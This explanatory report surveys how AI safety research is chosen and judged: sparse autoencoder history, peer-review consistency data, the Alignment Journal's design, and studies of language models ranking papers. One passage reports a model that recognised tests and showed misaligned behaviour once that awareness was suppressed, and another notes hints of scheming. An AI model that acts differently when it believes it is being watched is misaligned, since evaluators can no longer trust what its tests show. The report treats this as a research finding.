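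Laboratories nevertheless kept using sparse autoencoders. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The same day, OpenAI published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to investigate bad behaviour. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool.

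By then Anthropic was also working on alternatives. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into text, because the output of sparse autoencoders is hard to read. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

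### What followed evidence and what followed attention

The early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had some basis. Two groups had used them to find recognisable concepts, and the method still worked on much larger models. But hardly anyone had compared it with simpler methods, so researchers committed much effort before they knew whether it was better. Google DeepMind's team says it learned little about this in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Committing effort this early isn't by itself evidence of distortion, since researchers have to try a new method to get evidence about it.

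Google DeepMind's own specialists spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, so inexperienced researchers copying famous laboratories can't fully explain the attention the method received. The specialists blame their choice of measurements, because they had tried to improve the balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction without knowing whether this made the autoencoders more useful. They also describe a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards "fancy" techniques.

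The case that researchers copied one another is stronger for superposition, the idea behind the method. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field accepted superposition because of a few famous examples that researchers had misread. One was a circuit in an image model that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. They published no other circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else. If Cammarata is right, many researchers who seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently were relying on the same evidence, as in an information cascade.

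Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one recent language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. But the essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire, where Cammarata works.

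Google DeepMind published its negative results and its change of priorities in the same post, so it is hard to tell what made researchers reconsider in 2025. People who followed the evidence and people who followed the laboratory would have changed direction at the same time. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues came out a month earlier, but it shares two authors with the post, so it isn't a separate test.

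Forum voters, at least, did not favour good news about the method. Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists 58 points on the Alignment Forum for the negative results, and 36 and 40 for the summary and full text of the team's first progress update. The large laboratories also disagreed about how useful the method was, so researchers who wanted to copy a famous laboratory had no single example to follow.

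Counting papers can't settle the question. Critical studies count as papers on sparse autoencoders too, and a paper published in 2025 often reflects a decision made in 2024. Better data would include:

- the dates on which researchers started and abandoned projects, which training programmes and funders could supply from applications and progress reports;
- the response to equally strong negative results from famous and little-known groups, since evidence should persuade people whoever produced it;
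- blind review scores and later citations for papers on sparse autoencoders and on rival methods.

A training programme could also run an experiment. It could give all applicants the same summaries of several research areas, show a randomly chosen group the laboratories' names and citation counts as well, and compare the projects the two groups propose.

### Other reasons for the imbalance

Interpretability papers may be common partly because they can take little computing power to produce. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, using an open model. By contrast, researchers could not study scheming in real models until models became capable of something like it. Google DeepMind lists hints of scheming and awareness of being tested among the behaviours that earlier models did not show. Company researchers can also start on such subjects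 earlier because they have access to the newest models and their training records.

Results are easier to measure in some subjects than in others. Researchers can report that a new sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations more accurately than the last one, and reviewers can check the number. Agent foundations and AI welfare have no comparable score. This probably explains much of the gap between interpretability and agent foundations at conferences. It would also explain why theory did so much better on forums, where authors don't need to satisfy reviewers with benchmark results.

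Philanthropic funding is highly concentrated. Of the safety papers at the three conferences, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and ten acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder. Those 120 are a fifth of the papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but about one in 20 of all the safety papers. A single funder's preferences could therefore shape what the dedicated safety organisations study without much direct effect on the rest of the literature. If those preferences explain interpretability's lead, that lead should be larger among the papers Open Philanthropy supported.

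Training programmes can multiply the influence of a few mentors. In its account of its change of direction, Google DeepMind gives three MATS projects that its team supervised as examples. A mentor who takes on new people every year starts many careers in the same subject. This explanation overlaps with social signals, because applicants may choose mentors by reputation.

Companies' neglect of the risks of deployed products suggests that they also have commercial reasons to prefer some subjects. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study these subjects.

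Finally, interpretability may attract researchers because it works. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then altered its activations to suppress this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind points out that the best tool for this was a steering vector, a simple adjustment to the activations calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts, rather than a sparse autoencoder.

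## Peer review and the planned Alignment journal

Peer reviewers read a paper before judging it, so their verdict should be a better guide to quality than a count of likes or votes. Experiments at a large machine learning conference suggest that one committee's decision is useful evidence, but that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Much alignment research never goes through peer review, and a new journal opened in October 2026 to change that.

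### When two committees review the same paper

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had both groups review those papers independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They again had two groups review a tenth of the papers, and did not tell the reviewers.

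The 2021 figures count papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as rejected by both committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
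| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

In 2021, a paper had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15 per cent chance if the other had rejected it. Acceptance is therefore informative, but rejection is a poor reason to ignore a paper that looks relevant.

The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If the two committees' errors are independent, the correlation between one committee's scores and any measure of quality can't exceed the square root of that figure, which is 0.77 for 2021. Review scores could therefore be a much better guide than karma, which has a correlation of about 0.4 with later votes. But their correlation with quality could also be lower than 0.77, because reviewers who share a prejudice can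 agree with each other without being right.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had overseen the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45 per cent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper, which may have increased the disagreement.

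Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled each reviewer's score for a paper as

score = f + b + ε,

where f is the part on which all the paper's reviewers agree, b is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores (1.27 out of 2.55) was individual opinion. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three such reviewers, the second committee accepted about 63 per cent of the first one's choices. The real figure was about 50 per cent, but with so few accepted papers the difference could be chance. In the simulation, adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, though each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

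NeurIPS also highlights a few accepted papers with a talk or a "spotlight", which readers may take to mean that they are the best. In 2021 the two committees highlighted 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common. The published counts imply that when one committee highlighted a paper, the other rejected it outright 48 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for papers the first committee accepted without highlighting. The numbers are small, and chairs choose highlights partly for broad interest, which is a matter of taste. Still, a reader has little reason to prefer a spotlight paper to any other accepted paper.

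### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

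That conclusion treats citations as a measure of a paper's worth, which is doubtful. Papers that reached the top of arXiv's daily lists by luck gained citations, and papers from famous laboratories probably do too. Reviewers were also judging quality, which the 2014 form separated from likely impact. Their impact ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with citations, at 0.16. A careful proof that few people need may deserve a high score and still attract fewer citations than a flawed dataset that everyone uses.

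The accepted papers also had a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, but this explains only a little of why the correlation was so low. If scores varied twice as much among all submissions as among the accepted papers, the standard correction would raise the correlation only from 0.05 to 0.10.

So the result fits three explanations equally well: only reviewers' judgements track quality, only citations do, or both are poor measures of it. A third measure, such as whether other researchers could reproduce a paper's findings, would help to decide between them.

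The weak correlation is a problem for the study of AK and Komatsuzaki's posts on X, which used review scores to check that promoted papers were no better than their matched controls. If the scores of accepted papers hardly predict citations, equal scores are weak evidence that the two groups would have been cited equally without the posts.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Reviewers will make mistakes, and inconsistent mistakes may do less harm because the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. An unlucky author can also try again, and 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 appeared at other conferences or in journals. But if most reviewers prefer experiments with benchmark results, theoretical papers will do badly wherever their authors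 send them.

### Reviewing under heavier loads

Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become more arbitrary. The reviewing load has grown a great deal since then. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many main-conference papers in 2025 as in 2022, and reviewers also had to read the papers that were rejected.

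Some editors have changed their procedures because reviewers were poorly matched to papers. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed its papers like a conference, dropped its single annual deadline. Its editors said that when they assigned all the reviewers at once, the choice depended on who was available and not necessarily on who knew the subject. They hope that reviewing throughout the year will let them find experts.

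Reviewers are also becoming choosier. Those who adopt the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they can't assume the authors stand behind every claim. If many reviewers do this, such papers will wait longer or go to less selective reviewers. The shortage of reviewers extends well beyond machine learning. In *Peer Review Week at JEB*, Cook and Reuter (2026) describe rising submissions and a limited pool of busy reviewers, based on their experience editing an evolutionary biology journal.

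These accounts are good evidence of strain, but they don't measure its effect on decisions. A third two-committee experiment at NeurIPS would show whether decisions are still as consistent as they were in 2021.

Even if reviewing were reliable, readers would still have to choose among papers, since all 999 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 had passed review. Review is also slow. In 2021, NeurIPS authors waited four months for a decision, while curators on X usually share a preprint within a day or so.

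### Alignment work that nobody reviews

The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in October, argue that no existing outlet suits alignment research well. They say traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in model capabilities and draw on a limited pool of rushed reviewers. Workshops sometimes support good alignment research, but they filter papers poorly and don't provide the formal publications that help a researcher's career. On forums, a few popular posts get deep scrutiny, while most others get little expert attention.

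The new journal's founders have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but their complaint fits the scarcity of agent foundations papers at the three large conferences. The counts cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers rejected theoretical work or researchers never submitted it.

Forum users have tried to review alignment work themselves. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, an organizer of LessWrong's yearly review urged alignment researchers to write in-depth reviews of posts from 2021. Users had already nominated 88 alignment posts. The organizer had hesitated to set up anything more official because the field was too young to have shared standards of quality.

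Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that it would work. Shah often found alignment posts confused or poorly argued, but thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. Another commenter replied that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch many errors, partly because forum commenters often knew too little about machine learning to judge the details of a paper.

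Shah also expected reviewers to repeat old arguments, already familiar to readers in the field, about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A review of the details would be more useful because it would help readers decide how much weight to give the evidence. One commenter suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on the importance of the work and one on its methods.

The work involved was another problem. Shah already gave authors private comments, mostly on papers, and guessed that making them public would take perhaps ten times as much work. A public review has to make sense to people with very different backgrounds, and Shah would hold it to a higher standard. A defender of the idea replied that the reviews don't all have to be written at once, since each thoughtful one is useful by itself.

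### How the Alignment Journal works

The Alignment Journal's founders have tried to address the problems of cost and expertise by paying reviewers. They proposed a starting scale of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. They expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

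The editors look for suitable reviewers by listing submissions publicly and letting anyone volunteer. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but the editors will usually invite at most one of them. The editors have also tried using a language model to suggest candidates, and the Alignment Journal team is developing other AI tools for peer review.

Under the founders' tentative plan, authors don't know who is reviewing their paper, but the journal normally publishes the reviewers' names if it accepts the paper. This gives reviewers credit for good work. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, and the founders acknowledge that someone who unfairly blocks a good paper may therefore face no consequences.

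Reviewers can see who wrote the paper. The founders think hiding authors' names is hopeless when authors post preprints and language models can help identify who wrote them. Showing the names leaves the journal open to the kind of bias towards famous names and employers that appeared in the WSDM experiment.

The Alignment Journal's scope is narrow. Under its criteria, a paper's main claim should still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark used. Theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments qualify, and the editors particularly want negative results. They normally turn away benchmarks, tests of models' abilities that add no theory, and interpretability papers that describe findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They are also unlikely to consider governance work for now.

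A journal with this scope could give theory some of the expert attention it lacks at conferences. It will do little to help readers sort through the hundreds of papers a year on interpretability and attacks on models, because most of them probably fall outside its scope.

On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three, and two of the papers had none.

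### What a reviewer's abstract could change

Each paper the journal publishes will carry a second abstract, written by a reviewer for potential readers. The founders first called it a "reviewer abstract" and now call it a "review summary". It should explain the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. Authors can ask for changes to it, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't reach agreement with the reviewers and editors.

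The founders tried this with papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and told reviewers to describe specific faults and avoid an overall verdict. One paper, by Abram Demski, was about updateless decision theory, a proposed theory of rational choice. In the paper's abstract, Demski criticised earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the new theorems also relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. But Herrmann recommended the paper to people interested in updateless decision theory or in how to compare decision theories.

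A mathematician and a decision theorist could read that summary in two or three minutes and reasonably make opposite choices. Acceptance alone would have given both the same information. If the field used such summaries, researchers would choose different papers and would be less likely to all read the same few and overlook the rest. Publishing the reasons for a judgement also helps prevent information cascades.

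Another ODYSSEY paper had a famous co-author, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. An anonymous reviewer described its main result as useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results". Someone drawn to the paper by Aaronson's name could use the review to decide whether it was worth reading.

The founders were pleased with the summaries and saw little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording, but they did not measure whether the summaries changed what people chose to read. The journal could test this by showing the summary to a random half of its visitors, recording who opens the paper, and later asking those who did whether it was worth reading.

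### What could go wrong

The summaries may come too late to influence many readers. The journal requires authors to post a preprint before submitting, so most interested people will first see a paper with only its abstract, its authors' names and perhaps some posts on X to judge it by. At ODYSSEY, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond after the conference. Theoretical work usually stays relevant longer than a new training technique, so a delay of some months matters less for this journal than it would for one covering the latest models.

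Finding reviewers may be harder than paying them. Reviewing the 999 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 at $3,000 each would cost about $3 million, which a large funder could afford. But the reviews would take thousands of hours that reviewers could otherwise spend on research. Some experts, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas, also can't accept the money. The founders offer to donate the fee to charity instead, which they admit is a weaker incentive. They also worry that payment could make people less willing to review out of goodwill.

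The journal could also become one more prestige signal. Its advisory board includes Aaronson; Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train language models; and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The founders want to attract strong papers with awards such as Paper of the Year, and researchers in a hurry may look at the award instead of reading the summary. The founders concede that editors would choose the winners less openly than reviewers decide on acceptance. If the editors' choices are as hard to reproduce as the NeurIPS highlights, luck will decide much of who wins, and cumulative advantage could then turn a lucky award into a lasting lead.

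### Public evaluations without a journal

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of research, avoids some of these problems because it does not publish the papers it evaluates. Authors can still send their work to a journal, and readers get assessments of research that has already appeared elsewhere. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) lists earlier evaluations of an expert survey on safety practices for advanced AI and of a forecasting tournament on existential risks.

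Delay is a problem here too. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an influential analysis of how much further reinforcement learning could improve AI models, based partly on estimates from charts with hidden axes. Six months later, The Unjournal's organisers knew of no independent check of Ord's chain of calculations. They were still deciding whether to commission one, and newer research had since changed what was known about the question.

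In replies to the organisers, The Unjournal's contributors suggested ways to speed up evaluation. Lorenzo Pacchiardi proposed reserving evaluators' time before choosing the papers, and asking each evaluator to spend about an hour examining one crucial claim. David Manheim suggested quick reviews of documents that rarely go through peer review, such as AI companies' technical reports. An hour's check would cover only part of a paper, but readers could have the result while still deciding whether to read the paper.

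## Language models as readers and rankers of safety research

A language model can read every new safety paper within days of release, which no researcher, curator or review committee can do. Researchers can ask it to summarise each paper, pick out the ones relevant to a question, or rank them by how worthwhile they are to read. Because the model works from the text of the paper, this could replace proxy signals such as citations and famous names. But those signals can still affect the results through the choice of candidate papers, the authors' details on the first page, and what the model learned in training.

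### A database of papers read by Claude

A former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built the database of nearly 4,000 safety papers mentioned earlier. The aim was to describe each paper briefly enough that a model could look through all the descriptions and choose the papers that would help with a specific problem. Claude found the 350 or so starting papers, and the trader then added papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 additions it confidently classified as AI safety and recorded a summary, subject tags, the authors and the year for each.

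The builder found the database helpful for planning projects because it could list the papers that used a particular technique, such as sparse autoencoders, or find good datasets in little-known papers. Models are well suited to these requests because anyone can check the answer by opening the paper, and a paper with no citations can appear next to a famous one.

However, the three-citation rule for adding papers made citations matter again, because a paper had to cite at least three of the original 350. A paper could qualify without being cited itself, so the rule was fairer to new work than sorting by citation count would be, but it could still disadvantage neglected areas. Suppose that every paper has 30 references. If each reference in a mainstream paper has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the original 350, the paper has a 96 per cent chance of qualifying. If the chance per reference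 is only 5 per cent, as it might be in a neglected area, the paper's chance of qualifying falls to 19 per cent.

The original 350 probably favoured well-known work too, since a model finds that most easily. The builder acknowledges that the database is biased towards its starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. The classification of 55,794 conference papers described earlier avoided the bias towards starting papers by using a complete list, although it left out everything that the three conferences had not accepted.

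Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and the computing power they required, but the builder advised readers not to rely much on these scores. Novelty is hard to judge from one paper because it requires knowing what earlier researchers did, rather than simply accepting the paper's account of their work.

### How often models agree with safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge the merit of safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 experiment proposals, then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

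Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, 21 per cent to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty, and 17 per cent to somebody misreading the proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

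For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent.

Even 60 per cent is weak evidence of good judgement. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60 per cent on average. But two other results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning, and it scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Many of those pairs share a proposal, so they provide less evidence than 74 independent comparisons would.

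Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model that guesses can easily score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. A researcher who describes a problem to a model and asks for the most important papers on it may therefore get the papers that most closely match the description instead.

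One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers and Fable 5 were both tested unfairly, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. The objection is reasonable if the results are used to decide which research to fund. It matters less for triage, where ten minutes is a long time; Rohin Shah needed about five to decide whether an item belonged in the *Alignment Newsletter*.

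### What agreement with experts measures

The 77 per cent figure for human researchers isn't a measure of how often they are right. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 0.77, q must be about 0.87. A model that was always right would then agree with the researchers only 87 per cent of the time, and one that agreed with them 60 per cent of the time would be right about 64 per cent of the time.

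The researchers' errors probably aren't independent, though, because all ten came from two organisations, the MATS training programme and the research centre Constellation, and may share the same enthusiasms. A similar test in 2024 would probably have given higher scores to models that rated work on sparse autoencoders highly. Agreement shows whether a model could stand in for these researchers' opinions, but not whether the research would turn out to be useful. The researchers also judged proposals, while someone choosing papers can look at results.

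Other tests use citations as the standard. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations, because this doesn't require experts and favours work that others can build on. But a model that does well on such a test may have learned only to predict attention. If developers trained models to predict citations and researchers used them to choose papers, cumulative advantage would continue even if nobody looked at citation counts.

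In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 in four areas of computing, then compared more than 90,000 research proposals from the models with the papers that people published in 2026. The models matched the research communities' broad directions much better than their specific approaches, and they cited different literature.

In a blind review covering four areas, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This is evidence against the idea that models differ from the community because they notice good ideas that people have overlooked. However, none of the areas was AI safety, and the experts may have undervalued unfamiliar ideas.

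A comparison by The Unjournal was more encouraging. The strongest models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, gave papers overall ratings that correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlated with one another. But the comparison had only about 33 to 45 paired evaluations, so the margins of error were wide.

### Famous papers and famous names

When models suggest references, they strongly favour well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields. Among the real ones, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model. The median for papers in those fields was between 50 and 100.

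That comparison exaggerates the bias, because people's reference lists are also full of highly cited papers. A fairer test compares models' references with the ones people choose. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models favoured highly cited, recent papers with short titles in prestigious venues even more strongly than people did. Biases by country, gender and ethnicity were weaker in models' references than in people's, and models sometimes slightly corrected them.

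Models probably recall famous papers better because so many documents in their training data mention them. In *How LLMs Cite*, the two models that invented the most references, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also cited papers with the lowest median citation counts. A model may avoid inventing papers partly by sticking to famous ones. Giving a model a complete list of candidate papers should reduce its dependence on memory.

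Using a language model to rank papers doesn't remove the influence of the authors' names if the list includes them. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, asked GPT-4o-mini to assess ten papers from PNAS, a leading general science journal. They gave each paper invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. In all three broad fields of science, the model gave the same papers lower quality scores when the invented authors were at the less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject a paper was smaller and less certain.

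GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and newer models may behave differently, but other models have shown the bias too. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) tested nine models as reviewers of machine learning papers and found that they consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, often mentioned a weaker institution as a possible concern but never mentioned a stronger one. QwQ-32B sometimes overcompensated and gave the paper from the weaker institution a higher score.

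A model may recognise a paper even without its authors' names. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers without seeing any names, because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. Howell and colleagues had to change the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers. A model is less likely to recognise new preprints posted after its training, unless their authors had already circulated the work.

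### Different models, similar choices

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, found that models share preferences even when they can't see who wrote a paper or how many citations it has. The researchers used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, changed the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. In each of 120 trials, a model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short piece that could cite at most ten.

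The experiment covered 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 12 papers that a model cited most often received between 23 and 30 per cent of its citations, compared with 15.6 per cent if it had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each of those papers appeared in about 30 trials.

Models from different companies made similar choices. When two models saw the same 30 papers, they shared about twice as many choices as random selection would produce. Combining models therefore did little to spread citations. Even the best mixture had 55 per cent of the average model's excess concentration. Researchers who switch between companies' models therefore get less independent advice than they might expect.

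The shared preference came mainly from the papers' content. Rewording the titles and abstracts without changing their meaning made almost no difference. The models tended to favour theory and core methods over applications, such as a paper on 3D object detection. If the same preference exists in safety research, relying on models might help theoretical work, which citation counts and GitHub stars undervalue. Nobody seems to have tested this.

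Models could make similar choices because they correctly recognise the best papers. Alemohammad and colleagues argue against this explanation because eight experts' combined choices in 53 of the same trials looked random. But one expert completed 41 of those trials, and the experts' preferences were too inconsistent to show which papers deserved citing.

In pilot runs without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference among them. A researcher who asks a model for every relevant paper should therefore get a less skewed list than one who asks for the ten best.

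### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If many scientists rely on similar tools, they may end up studying fewer subjects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

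They then used another model to convert each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. They measured how far apart the papers in random batches were, which they call knowledge extent. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had a personal incentive to use it even if it narrowed science as a whole.

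Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards established problems with plenty of data. But part of the narrowing could come from how it was measured. Papers that use neural networks share vocabulary and methods, which would make their lists of numbers more similar even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers. Comparing them with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help separate the two explanations.

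The study offers little evidence on how researchers choose what to read. It covers AI as a research tool, mostly older data analysis techniques rather than language models, and deliberately excludes computer science. A biologist who trains a neural network on protein data is limited to subjects with large datasets, but an alignment researcher who asks a model for reading suggestions is not. If those suggestions narrow what alignment researchers read, it would have to be because models recommend the same papers, as they did in the knowledge distillation experiment.

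### AI in peer review

Conferences and journals have begun using models to help review papers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, provided an AI-written review for each of 22,977 submissions, clearly labelled and without a score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The AI reviews had the largest advantages in spotting technical errors, raising points that nobody had considered, and suggesting improvements to the presentation.

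The AI reviews were weaker on novelty and significance, which matter most for triage, and they gave too much space to minor faults. About 47 per cent of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49 per cent said it had missed things people would catch. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation.

Each review cost less than a dollar and was ready within a day. At that price, reviewing all 999 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 would cost less than $1,000, compared with about $3 million for human reviewers on the Alignment Journal's pay scale. A model could therefore check papers that no expert will review, including preprints and forum posts, and point out possible errors for a reader to confirm.

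Scores from AI reviewers are less useful. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which the ratings in fully AI-written reviews were too similar to separate good papers from bad ones. A reader who sorted papers by those ratings would be relying on tiny differences.

In 2025, ICLR used a language model to check more than 20,000 reviews for vague or unprofessional comments and for criticisms already addressed in the paper, then privately sent suggestions to the reviewers. About 27 per cent of the reviewers made changes, and people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time.

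The Alignment Journal's founders want to start by using language models for tasks where an editor can easily check the output, such as suggesting reviewers and flagging serious errors in new submissions. They may also give reviewers an AI-written report on the paper, but only after each reviewer has submitted their own first report. Otherwise several reviewers could repeat the same AI criticism, and an editor might mistake it for independent agreement.

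### Choosing tasks for a model

A researcher can often replace a request for the best papers with questions whose answers can be checked. For example, they could ask which papers on sparse autoencoders compare them with a linear probe, test them on more than one model, or report a negative result, and then decide which of these features matter. If a ranking is unavoidable, it helps to remove the authors' names and compare each pair of papers in both orders, since the order affected models' answers in TASTE.

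Some research also provides a quick test of whether a model chose its reading well. Anthropic built automated alignment researchers that search the literature, propose a way to fix one fault in a model, and train the model for about 30 minutes. A safety benchmark then measures whether the fix worked. If an automated researcher builds on a poor paper, the benchmark will usually show it within the hour. Theory and governance research have no comparable test, so a model could misjudge a paper's importance for years before anyone noticed.
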